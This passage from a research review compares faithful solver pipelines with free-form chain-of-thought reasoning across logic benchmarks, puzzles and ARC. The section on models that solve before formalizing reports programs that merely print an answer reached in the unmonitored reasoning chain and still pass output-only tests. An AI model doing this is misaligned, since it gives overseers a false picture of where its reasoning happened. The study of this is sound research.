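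Small models did not always fail. LINC with StarCoder+, an open 15.5-billion-parameter model trained largely on code, beat GPT-4's free-form reasoning on ProofWriter by 10 points. StarCoder+ had several attempts at each question, and its training included far more code than Vicuna's.

Feng and colleagues trained the open models to reason without a solver. They changed the source code of Pyke, one of the solvers that *Logic-LM* used, so that it printed each step of its deductions, and trained the models to write such steps themselves. The best model scored 89.5% on ProofWriter and 96.4% on PrOntoQA, ahead of *Logic-LM* with GPT-4 on both. However, because the model now writes the answer itself, its reasoning is no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

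### Where chain-of-thought helped in the first place

How much accuracy a faithful design can lose depends on how much free-form reasoning gains over answering directly. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague et al. (2024) reviewed results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Across the papers, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it. On MMLU exam questions, chain-of-thought made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

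They then separated planning from execution. A model first wrote a plan as a program or a set of logical formulas. In one version the model stated the answer directly from the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step in text, and in a third an interpreter or solver ran the plan. Most of the benefit of chain-of-thought came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the interpreter or solver worked through them better than the model did.

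In 2024, free-form reasoning was therefore useful mainly on tasks that a solver could take over. That favors solver pipelines, although comparing the two only on mathematics and logic will make the pipelines look better than they would across a wider range of tasks. On other tasks, a chain of thought added so little that a developer who wanted faithfulness could often have dropped it. StrategyQA is a partial exception, at least with an older model, since free-form chains raised Codex's accuracy on it by 8.6 points in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

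### Did accuracy and faithfulness go together?

In Lyu and colleagues' results, handing calculation to an interpreter guaranteed faithfulness, and it raised accuracy when calculation was what the model got wrong. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which was that there was a "strong synergy" between faithfulness and accuracy.

The mathematics results show most clearly that the pipeline helped more when problems needed more computation. With greedy decoding, it gained 9.0 points on GSM8K, where problems take up to eight steps, and 0.2 on ASDiv, where most take one or two. PAL also tested this by putting much larger numbers, of up to seven digits, into GSM8K problems, which made them harder to compute but no harder to understand. Free-form accuracy fell from 65.6% to less than 25%, while the pipeline stayed above 60%.

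Voting captured some of that gain without an interpreter. With 40 votes, the pipeline's lead on GSM8K shrank from 9.0 points to 2.0, a gap that could be chance, since its standard error is about 1.6 points by the formula for separate sets of questions. Voting corrects arithmetic slips because a model that slips in one chain will often get the same step right in others, and the wrong answers differ from each other. The lead also shrank in PAL and Program of Thoughts, but all three papers used the same published free-form score of 78.0% as their baseline, so their results are not fully independent. On CLUTRR, however, voting lowered free-form accuracy from 48.5% to 45.7% and raised the pipeline's by 13 points. The worked examples there needed only two or three steps and the test questions up to ten, and free-form chains apparently went wrong too consistently for voting to correct them.

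Faithful CoT's lead also shrank as models improved. Lyu and colleagues repeated the five mathematics benchmarks with four other OpenAI models, and its relative gain over the best baseline for each model fell from 16.1% with the weakest to 11.0%, 9.4% and, with GPT-4, 4.6%. The decline continued on the logic benchmarks when reasoning models arrived. Comparing Faithful CoT only with free-form chain-of-thought hides this trend, because GPT-4 scored a strangely low 64.9% with free-form chain-of-thought on GSM8K, 30 points behind Faithful CoT's 95.0%. OpenAI had published 92.0% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, and least-to-most prompting scored 91.8% in Lyu and colleagues' own runs, so the real gap was nearer 3 points.

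In a further test on the mathematics benchmarks, with voting, Lyu and colleagues enforced their three rules for the English subquestions and the Python underneath. This part of the design exists for the reader's sake, and enforcing it lowered accuracy. The rule against circular dependencies between subquestions had almost no effect by itself, but all three together lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on SVAMP, 0.1 on MultiArith, 3.2 on ASDiv and 5.5 on AQuA. Compared with free-form chain-of-thought with voting, the pipeline went from 2.0 points ahead to 3.0 behind on GSM8K, and from 2.0 ahead to 3.9 behind on SVAMP. It stayed ahead only on AQuA, by 3.9 points on 254 questions.

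## What happened to the gap when reasoning models arrived?

By 2025, solver pipelines had almost no lead left on the logic benchmarks where they had once beaten GPT-4's free-form reasoning by 11 to 12 points. The newer models make few mistakes in deductions of up to five steps, so a solver has little to correct. On longer deductions and larger searches, access to a solver or to code still raised accuracy, by 14 points in one test and by up to 40 in another. But models that reason at length often solve a problem before they write the program, which affects both the accuracy comparison and the guarantee of faithfulness.

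### The old benchmarks, repeated

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke tested four leading 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner (DeepSeek-R1), and gave each method one attempt per question. In the free-form runs, the model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. In the solver runs, the model translated the problem into formulas, fixed rules converted them into the solver's syntax, and the solver ran once. Two of the benchmarks, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, need deductions of up to five steps. The third, LogicalDeduction, involves ordering a few objects, such as five cars at a show from oldest to newest. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

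| Model | Average gap, all three benchmarks | ProofWriter gap | ProofWriter, free-form | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction gap | LogicalDeduction, free-form | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +2.23 | 96.43 | 98.66 | −0.33 | 100.00 | 99.67 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | +0.36 | +1.74 | 96.87 | 98.61 | −0.67 | 100.00 | 99.33 |
| GPT-5 | −0.13 | +0.06 | 98.60 | 98.66 | −0.44 | 100.00 | 99.56 |
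| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.25 | +0.26 | 98.40 | 98.66 | −1.00 | 99.67 | 98.67 |

All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with both methods, which pulls the averages towards zero.

Most of the change in the gap since Logic-LM's tests of GPT-4 came from better free-form reasoning. In those tests, GPT-4 reasoning freely scored 68.1% on ProofWriter and 75.3% on LogicalDeduction. GPT-5 now scores 98.6% and 100%. The pipelines improved too, but some of the early ones used a formal language poorly suited to the questions. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate the same benchmarks into three languages. On LogicalDeduction, the pipeline scored 90.0% with satisfiability constraints, 42.0% with first-order logic and 36.3% with logic programming, where the model writes facts and if-then rules. On ProofWriter,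 first-order logic scored highest at 95.5%, followed by logic programming at 78.8% and constraints at 63.8%. Logic-LM had used logic programming on ProofWriter. With a better choice of language, GPT-4's pipeline was already within about three points of the pipelines of 2025.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also let GPT-4 choose the language for each question, which gave 96.0% on ProofWriter and 91.3% on LogicalDeduction. They ran no free-form baseline, so their figures don't measure the gap. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke picked a suitable solver for each benchmark by hand. A deployed pipeline would have to choose automatically, and a wrong choice can lower accuracy by far more than the gaps in the table.

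### Are the remaining gaps real?

On LogicalDeduction, each gap is at most three questions out of 300. On ProofWriter, Gemini gains about 13 questions out of 600 and DeepSeek about 10. Both gains are at least two standard errors from zero, using the formula for separate sets of questions, so they are probably not due to chance.

Part of that gain comes from the worked examples that only the pipeline saw. When Wang and colleagues gave examples to the baseline too, free-form accuracy on ProofWriter rose to 97.3% for Gemini and DeepSeek, cutting the solver's lead to about 1.3 points for both. Recalculated with this baseline, the average gaps range from −0.35 points for GPT-5 to +0.33 for Gemini.

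Random guessing after a failed translation can't have affected the ProofWriter results much. A guess among three options is wrong two times in three, and the pipelines got only about 1.3% of questions wrong, so at most 2% of translations can have failed to run.

The pipelines' errors look systematic. Three of the four models scored 98.66% on ProofWriter, about 592 questions out of 600, with almost no variation over three runs. Different models would not usually make the same number of unrelated mistakes, so the errors may have a common source, such as the prompt or the conversion rules. Wrong labels in the benchmark can't explain all eight errors, because GPT-5 answered about 597 questions correctly on average when it reasoned freely with examples. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the pipeline's errors to models defining the same predicate (a property such as "is furry") more than once.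 Better engineering might fix some of these errors, but it could add at most 1.3 points on this benchmark.

### Longer deductions

To find questions that the models could still get wrong, Wang and colleagues generated their own with a method from an earlier benchmark, ProverQA. A program builds a proof backwards from a conclusion, a theorem prover checks the result, and a language model turns the formulas into a story. The deepest questions need 14 to 17 steps.

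In one of these questions, the solver reads 24 sentences about a baker called Mason and must decide whether it is true, false or uncertain that he does not make unfrosted cakes. This requires working backwards from several negative facts. Mason has no customers, so he does not sell products. Any baker who bakes cake sells products, so Mason does not bake cake. He would bake cake if he both preheated the oven and mixed ingredients. It follows from other sentences that he preheats the oven, so he does not mix ingredients. Several more chains like this lead to the answer, "true", but GPT-5 returned an empty response.

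The first four columns of figures below give the published accuracy, in percent, and the gap, in percentage points. Each level has 300 questions. The last two columns leave out questions whose correct answer is "uncertain" and are calculated from the published accuracy for each type of answer.

| Steps needed | Free-form | Solver | Gap | Free-form, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
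|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | +0.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | +0.7 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | +5.3 | 67.2 | 74.7 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | +8.3 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | +14.3 | 36.5 | 57.5 |

The tables omit the name of the model that produced these scores, but the accompanying error analysis uses GPT-5's answers. The gap at 14 to 17 steps has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at 6 to 9 steps is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it is less certain.

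Both methods do well on questions whose answer is "uncertain", even at the greatest depth, where free-form reasoning got 94% of them right and the solver 98%. A model that fails to complete a long deduction can answer "uncertain", much as a solver does when a premise is missing. On questions with a definite answer, the solver led by 21 points at 14 to 17 steps but still got more than four in ten wrong.

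A solver does not lose accuracy over long proofs, so the pipeline's decline must come from the translations. According to Wang and colleagues, the model has more trouble defining predicates and reusing them consistently as the deductions get deeper. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) likewise says that formalization quality limits many solver pipelines.

Four language models acting as judges classified 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers from free-form reasoning. They attributed 76% to faulty logic, 18% to invented facts and 6% to empty or incoherent responses. On questions with 14 to 17 steps, one error in eight was an empty or incoherent response. A free-form system that retried after an empty response would answer some of those questions correctly.

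The way Wang and colleagues built the questions may have shifted the gap in both directions. They had a language model answer each question from the text and discarded the question if the model's answer disagreed with the solver's answer to the underlying formulas. This removes questions with garbled wording, but also clear questions that were too hard for the model. The remaining questions therefore lean towards those that free-form reasoning can handle, which probably makes the solver's lead look smaller. However, every story began as a set of formulas, so its sentences may be easier to turn back into formulas than ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues for this reason regard the solver's advantage on these questions as an upper bound.

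They also added two kinds of distracting material to the questions that needed 6 to 9 steps. The first repeated existing facts and rules with a different person's name. Across five levels, from copying 20% of the original sentences to copying all of them, free-form accuracy stayed between 80.3% and 84.0% and the solver's between 85.7% and 87.0%, with no trend in either. The second added valid facts and rules that led to irrelevant conclusions. As the chance of adding them rose, free-form accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver's from 86.7% to 83.7%.

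These differences are small for 300 questions. Without distractions, free-form reasoning scored 78.7% on the same questions, lower than at any level of copied sentences. Irrelevant copied sentences are unlikely to make a question easier, so a difference of a few points probably reflects variation between runs. The solver was ahead in all ten distraction tests, by 2.7 to 6.7 points, but the tests reuse the same 300 questions, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate experiments would.

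The solver's lead also grew with the number of rules in a question, from 1.9 points in the group with the fewest rules to 10.6 in the group with the most. Questions with more rules tend to need deeper deductions, so this may be largely the same effect.

### The dispute over long puzzles

Some puzzles have solutions that are simple to program but very long to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

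*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others, which involve swapping checkers, getting people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocks World). The models had to write out their moves, and a simulator checked each one. The researchers took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the point of failure, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop a general ability to solve planning problems.

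*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that conclusion. Its tests asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. The comment reports "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens, and argues that the Apple study had confused the length of a solution with the difficulty of finding it. A Tower of Hanoi solution is long but each move is trivial to choose, while a Blocks World solution is much shorter but there are many possible moves at each step.

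The comment describes its tests as preliminary and gives no exact scores. It says the tests used the same models as the Apple study, but only one of the four it lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appears in that study. The others are Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

The token limit explains failures on the largest puzzles. With 15 disks, the 64,000-token limit leaves about two tokens per move, too few to name a disk and its destination. But according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models' solutions in the Apple study deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, with illegal moves and repeated positions. A ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and would fit within the limit even at 20 tokens per move.

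Small errors that add up over many moves could explain much of that decline. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. A correct program avoids this problem because it stays the same however long the solution is. Translating the problem into a program also takes little ability, since the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore close to the best possible case for a solver pipeline, which could gain nearly 100 points over free-form reasoning. Giving each move its own model call, a form of factored decomposition, would also avoid the long text.

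Free-form reasoning has since become reliable on other kinds of puzzle. In *HyperLogic*'s comparison of older benchmarks, three models from 2026, working without tools, scored 98.5% to 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, and 97% to 98% on SATBench, whose puzzles come from satisfiability problems.

None of these studies compares text with programs on competition mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues used such problems, but to compare reasoning models with standard ones. Given the same number of tokens, the two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, and the reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and had a larger lead on the 2025 exam. These results don't show how much using a program would have improved accuracy.

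### Agents that may use code

A pipeline forces the model to hand its work to a program. Many current systems instead give the model a sandbox, a separate environment where it can write and run code, and let it decide what to do there. *HyperLogic* includes a set of 100 questions, called Hard, designed to test models in this setup. Each question has about 8,700 Chinese characters of background and too many possible combinations for a model to list in text.

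Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on Hard in three ways. In direct answering, the model got one call and no tools. In the sandbox, it could write code and install solvers, with a limit of three hours per attempt. The third setup added the researchers' logic library to the sandbox, which lets the model describe a problem as variables and constraints and pass it to a suitable solver. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

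| Model | Direct | Sandbox | Gain from sandbox | Sandbox and library | Change from library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | +40.1 | 57.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | +26.6 | 45.7 | +5.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | +37.3 | 43.0 | +1.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | +27.3 | 38.3 | −1.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | +21.0 | 33.7 | +7.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | +17.7 | 31.3 | +10.6 |
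| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | +16.7 | 20.0 | −6.0 |

Direct answering hardly worked, and every model gained at least 16.7 points from the sandbox. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is slightly less comparable because its direct score excludes questions that its API refused to answer.

The library had a much smaller effect, helping five models and hurting two. With 100 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of questions alone, so several of these changes could easily be chance. The largest changes also appear when the comparison includes only attempts where the model returned an answer both times and had written code with the library. GLM-5.3 rose from 51.6% to 74.2% on these attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 59.3% to 42.6%. The researchers point out that a model must choose the right operations and express the rules in the library's syntax, or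 the solver will return a precise answer to the wrong question.

These agents are not faithful by construction. The agent reads the question, runs any code it chooses, and then writes the answer itself. It can report the program's output, change it, or ignore it and rely on its own reasoning, so the answer may depend on something that isn't in the code. The sandbox gains therefore show how much computation helps, not the accuracy gap of a solver pipeline.

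The agents' saved code suggests that they relied heavily on programs. When only the sandbox was available, five of the seven models wrote plain Python in 78% to 89% of the attempts that left any code. These programs typically listed candidate solutions and filtered them with the model's own rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote plain Python in 67% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol split its attempts about evenly between plain Python and an existing solver. Adding the library and its manual raised the share of attempts that used any solver by 19 to 45 percentage points, even for models that seldom used the library. Doubao used the library in 8% of attempts but imported another solver in 52%, up from 18%.

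A developer could turn such an agent into a solver pipeline by taking whatever its last program prints as the answer. This would lower accuracy on problems where the agent is right to reject the program's output and raise it where the agent is wrong to do so. The published results don't show how often either happens.

The reference answers may favor two of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both models translated every question using the same logic library, and solvers computed the answers. A human logic expert then reviewed both translations with the help of AI tools, corrected faulty ones, and released a question only if the two corrected translations gave the same answer. The researchers checked specifically for misreadings that the two models shared, but any they missed would count as correct. With the same library, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored only 45.7% and 57.0%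 in the test, so either the review must have changed a good deal or the models must have written the reference translations under easier conditions.

The errors on Base, the easier part of HyperLogic, suggest that solvers could help there too, although HyperLogic tested it only without tools. A language model classified the errors, and for every tested model, 50% to 64% came from missing valid cases or including invalid ones. A solver that searches every case would prevent these mistakes, but not the 12% to 26% that came from misread rules. The best two models have less to gain from exhaustive search than these figures suggest, since they made fewer errors on questions whose answers were long lists or large counts than on questions with short lists or small counts.

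### Models that solve the problem before translating it

A solver pipeline works only if the model translates the problem into formulas. In Wang and colleagues' tests of open models, the versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters had execution rates close to zero because they kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language, even though they were prompted to write formulas. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's training, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, left the small versions poor at following instructions.

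They also tested both methods on three small or medium-sized models. The table gives free-form accuracy, then solver accuracy, with the gap in brackets.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 → 95.0 (+4.8) | 95.6 → 97.6 (+2.0) | 86.3 → 96.0 (+9.7) |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5 → 88.8 (+8.3) | 98.8 → 89.6 (−9.2) | 89.0 → 80.7 (−8.3) |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8 → 45.0 (−53.8) | 99.6 → 59.0 (−40.6) | 98.0 → 74.0 (−24.0) |

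GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, lost the most accuracy. Its free-form answers were nearly perfect, but its pipeline scored only a little above guessing, which gives 33% on ProofWriter and 50% on PrOntoQA. The pipeline would get these scores if about 18% of its translations ran and gave the right answer and the rest ended in a guess.

Wang and colleagues say that open models of this size nearly match GPT-5 when they use a solver. This holds for Qwen3-32B, but Gemma3-27B trails GPT-5's pipeline by about 10 to 19 points in overall accuracy. The claim relies on accuracy among the questions whose formulas ran, which leaves out the questions that the model couldn't translate.

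Larger reasoning models do write the program, but they often solve the problem first. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 responses from three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning routes between meetings, solving logic grid puzzles and rearranging blocks. The prompt told each model to write a program in Python, the constraint language of the solver Z3 or the planning language PDDL, and to let the program find the solution.

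The researchers looked for passages in the chain of thought that did the solver's job by trying out or ruling out values. In a scheduling problem, for example, a model might work out when everyone is free and settle on a time, then write a program that searches for the time again. A language model labeled the paragraphs of the chains, and its labels agreed with a human's on 94% of a sample. Such passages appeared in 85% of the chains and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the chains, these passages already contained a complete answer.

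Usually the program computed its own answer without using that one. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) used something from the chain. In 47 cases the program only printed the chain's answer, and 40 of these were Python programs that GPT-OSS wrote for the route-planning task. In another 88 the model hard-coded some of the decisions, and in the remaining 28 it set up the search to reach the answer it already had.

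A program that only prints a schedule still meets the definition of faithful by construction, because the answer is exactly what the program computes. But the program contains none of the reasoning, which took place in the free-form chain. Nothing forces that chain to be faithful, so the guarantee doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the schedule is right. A test that scores only the output can't detect this problem, and all 26 printing programs with the right answer passed one.

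When the chain's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that ran their own search got the right answer. But 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the chain. The model had probably misread the problem in the same way both times, although the labels may also have missed some subtle copying.

If GPT-5 had already solved a ProofWriter question before it wrote the formulas, the solver condition would partly be measuring free-form reasoning, which could affect how we read the near-zero gaps on the old benchmarks. Outsiders can't check, because the APIs for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini return at most a summary of the model's reasoning. The evidence from the open models suggests that the effect on accuracy is small. On the same problems, programs were about as accurate after a lot of solving in the chain as after a little. Amonkar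 and colleagues also replaced the values in the problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran, so the model had nothing to solve. This removed 97% of the solver-like text with no loss of accuracy, while telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem removed only about a quarter of it.

Solving the problem twice also uses tokens that the solver was supposed to save. DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent an average of 6,123 of its 26,572 reasoning tokens per problem on work that the program then repeated. On the route-planning task, the average across models rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third.

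## What does it cost when a task does not fit a formal language?

A solver pipeline can get a question wrong even when its program runs and the solver makes no mistake, because the solver has only what the model wrote down. A language model reading the original question can draw on background knowledge, interpret vague words and allow for exceptions, but a program can do these things only if someone writes them into it. The best evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from grid puzzles that a system can solve with a program or with free-form reasoning. Since 2024, solver pipelines have scored between 18 points below and 21 points above free-form reasoning on these puzzles, and much of that range reflects how much computing the program writers could use.

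### What the solver never receives

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives a small example. A text states that when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. A faithful-looking translation has two lines:

- For all x and y, if Person(x) and Book(y) and Read(x, y), then GainsKnowledge(x).
- Read(Harry, Walden).

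To apply the rule, the solver also needs Person(Harry) and Book(Walden). The text states neither, because any reader knows them, so the solver returns "uncertain". A language such as Datalog, which treats whatever it cannot prove as false, would return "no".

Adding the two facts fixes this example, but to do so the model has to work out, before the proof exists, which of the many things it knows about Harry and *Walden* the proof will need.

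Exceptions cause a different kind of error. Someone who rereads a book they know by heart may learn nothing, but the formula covers every reader and every book, so the solver would conclude that this person gained knowledge. If the text said "a long book", the model would have to choose how many pages count as long, and some answers would depend on that choice.

These problems don't arise in ProofWriter because its texts state the facts and rules that the answers depend on, so the near-zero gaps there are weak evidence about ordinary prose. StrategyQA requires facts from outside the question, and Codex's pipeline lost 9.5 points on it.

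Some systems avoid the loss by keeping the original text. In one that the survey describes, Logic-of-Thought, a Python program derives further statements from the model's formulas, and a model translates them back into English and adds them to the question. The model then answers using the full question, so it still has the information that Harry is a person. But it answers in free-form text again, so its reasoning is no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

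### Puzzles that a program or a model can solve

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, lets researchers compare the two approaches on the same problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the one rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system can write the rule as a program and run it on the new grid, which makes the answer faithful by construction, or a model can produce the output grid directly.

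In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to solve grid puzzles. One copy writes a program (induction) and the other predicts the grid directly (transduction). Both learned from the same artificial puzzles, which language models had made by varying 100 to 160 hand-written Python programs. The direct predictor writes out no reasoning, so this experiment compares programs with direct answers, not with free-form chain-of-thought.

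At full size, the program writer produced 20,000 programs per puzzle. The system discarded every program that failed to reproduce the example grids, ran the rest on the new grid and took the most common output. To improve the direct predictor, Li and colleagues trained it briefly on each puzzle's examples before it answered. They also had it predict the grid under several altered versions of the puzzle and choose the most likely result. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in two tries.

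| Version and test set | Programs | Direct prediction | Gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, basic direct prediction, 400 public puzzles | 38.0 | 29.1 | +8.9 | not reported |
| Full size, improved direct prediction, 400 public puzzles | 38.0 | 43.0 | −5.0 | 56.75 |
| Scaled down, same public puzzles | 14.0 | 32.25 | −18.25 | 36.5 |
| Scaled down, private contest puzzles | 4 | 18 | −14 | 19 |

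The 5-point deficit has a standard error of about 3.5 points by the formula for separate sets of questions, so the two approaches did about equally well at full size. To fit the contest's computing limits, the scaled-down version wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle. The cuts reduced direct prediction's accuracy somewhat and eliminated most of the program writer's.

The combined system tries programs first and uses direct prediction if no program reproduces the examples. It scores 13.75 points higher than the better single approach, a large gain that arises because the two approaches solved different puzzles. To rule out chance, Li and colleagues trained many models of each type from different random starting points. Models of the same type tended to solve the same puzzles, and models of different types did not.

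The program writer did better on counting and on puzzles that combine several ideas, but the direct predictor did better on perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. A program needs an exact test for that, perhaps comparing the shape's width with its height, and a test that works for one shape may fail for an irregular one.

One advantage of programs over direct prediction is that a system can check them against the examples before using them. However, about 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples still gave the wrong grid on the test.

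According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), all the top scores in that year's contest also came from systems that combined the two approaches, while the best entries that used only one scored around 40%. A later system by Akyürek and colleagues scored 61.9% with Li and colleagues' program writer and an improved version of their direct predictor, and 47.1% without either model.

### From Python to English

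*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the system Jeremy Berman used to take first place on the original ARC puzzles in December 2024. The system had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many Python functions for each puzzle, scored them on the examples and had the model revise the best ones. It solved 53.6% of the puzzles.

About ten months later he replaced the Python with English, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. In the new system, Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, wrote 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. Other copies of Grok applied each set to the example grids, and the system scored the instructions by how closely the results matched the correct outputs. If no set was perfect, Grok revised the best five one at a time. If that also failed, it combined the best five into five new attempts. The system solved 79.6% of the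 original puzzles and 29.4% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 where the previous best score was 25%.

Berman's reason was that many ARC-AGI-2 rules depend on context and subtle patterns, and code capturing them would be long and would break easily. In an interview with the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, a developer who is apparently Berman also said that by 2025 models had become good enough to reason about written instructions and check them.

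The 26-point rise on the original puzzles doesn't measure the effect of switching to English, because the model changed too. Two weeks after Berman's Python result, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the same benchmark, though it cost $200 per puzzle, compared with $8.42 for his English system. Much of the gain probably came from stronger reasoning.

Switching to English instructions also lost the guarantee of faithfulness, because a model may misread the instructions or correct them from its own understanding of the puzzle. Berman reports more than 100,000 records of reasoning models producing plainly false instructions. For example, models called an asymmetrical object symmetrical and failed to see the error when corrected. A few lines of Python can test a shape for symmetry correctly, but finding the shape may be harder to program.

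### What the leading systems did in 2026

Many of the strongest ARC systems of 2026 write code again. The closest thing to a direct comparison with free-form reasoning is *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), in which the AI company Symbolica tested three models with and without its agent software. The agent can run Python as it works and hand parts of the puzzle to copies of itself, but it must finish with a Python function that solves the puzzle. The baseline is the same model reasoning in text. Scores are percentages on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

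| Model | Free-form | Agent that returns a function | Gap | Cost per puzzle, free-form and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0 | 85.3 | +6.3 | $3.81 and $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8 (on 107 puzzles) | 70.3 | +10.5 | $2.05 and $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2 | 49.6 | +21.4 | $1.37 and $10.40 |

The GPT-5.2 baseline covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles, of which it solved about 64. Depending on the 13 missing puzzles, its score on the full set would be between 53.3% and 64.2%, and the gap would be between 6 and 17 points. The gap for Opus 4.6 is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

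The agents also cost between 1.8 and 7.6 times as much. They could test their ideas on the examples and try again, while the baseline could not run anything. The gaps therefore combine the effects of code, feedback and extra computing, and they were reported by a company promoting its own software. Still, they are evidence that requiring a system to return a program need not reduce its accuracy on these puzzles.

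The agent can also see the new grid while it writes the function, so it could work out the answer in text and write a function that just returns it. Some of the open models in Amonkar and colleagues' tests did this on scheduling and planning problems. Symbolica's scores don't show how often its agent did so.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate answers per test grid. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at them as images, and eleven from writing code. The system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the organizers keep private, while the best single model on the leaderboard at the time scored 54.2%.

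Land ran all 29 candidates on 130 public test grids and recorded whether each type, code or text, solved each grid at least once. Code solved 18 that text missed, and text solved 7 that code missed. Code therefore led by 8.5 points, with a paired standard error of 3.8. Code also had three more candidates than text, which may explain part of the lead. The comparison counts a grid as solved if any candidate was right, whereas a real system has to pick one.

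Some puzzles clearly suited one type of candidate. One requires enlarging a small region as if through a lens, and 7 of 10 image candidates solved it, compared with 1 of 8 text candidates and none of the 11 that wrote code. Another requires following the edge of a shape, and only candidates that wrote code solved it.

Three copies of GPT-5.2 chose the answer by reading all the candidates' reasoning together and writing out the grids they thought most likely to be right. They solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have, but the answer came from a model's judgment even when the chosen grid was a program's output. A system could keep more of the guarantee by letting the judges pick only among programs and returning the chosen program's output unchanged, though it would lose the grids that only text or images solved.

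Other teams have the model write code for each puzzle:

- Poetiq's system has GPT-5.2 write a program, runs and checks it, fixes errors and combines several runs, according to The Decoder.
- Imbue (2026) starts from one Python program and repeatedly has a model improve the better versions, much as Berman's first system did.
- Confluence Labs reports 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $11.77 each, from models directed to write code that describes each rule.

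Scores on public puzzles may be too high, because developers can tune their systems on them. Free-form reasoning also improved very quickly. Imbue notes that the best model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 54.2% at the start of 2026, and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by late February.

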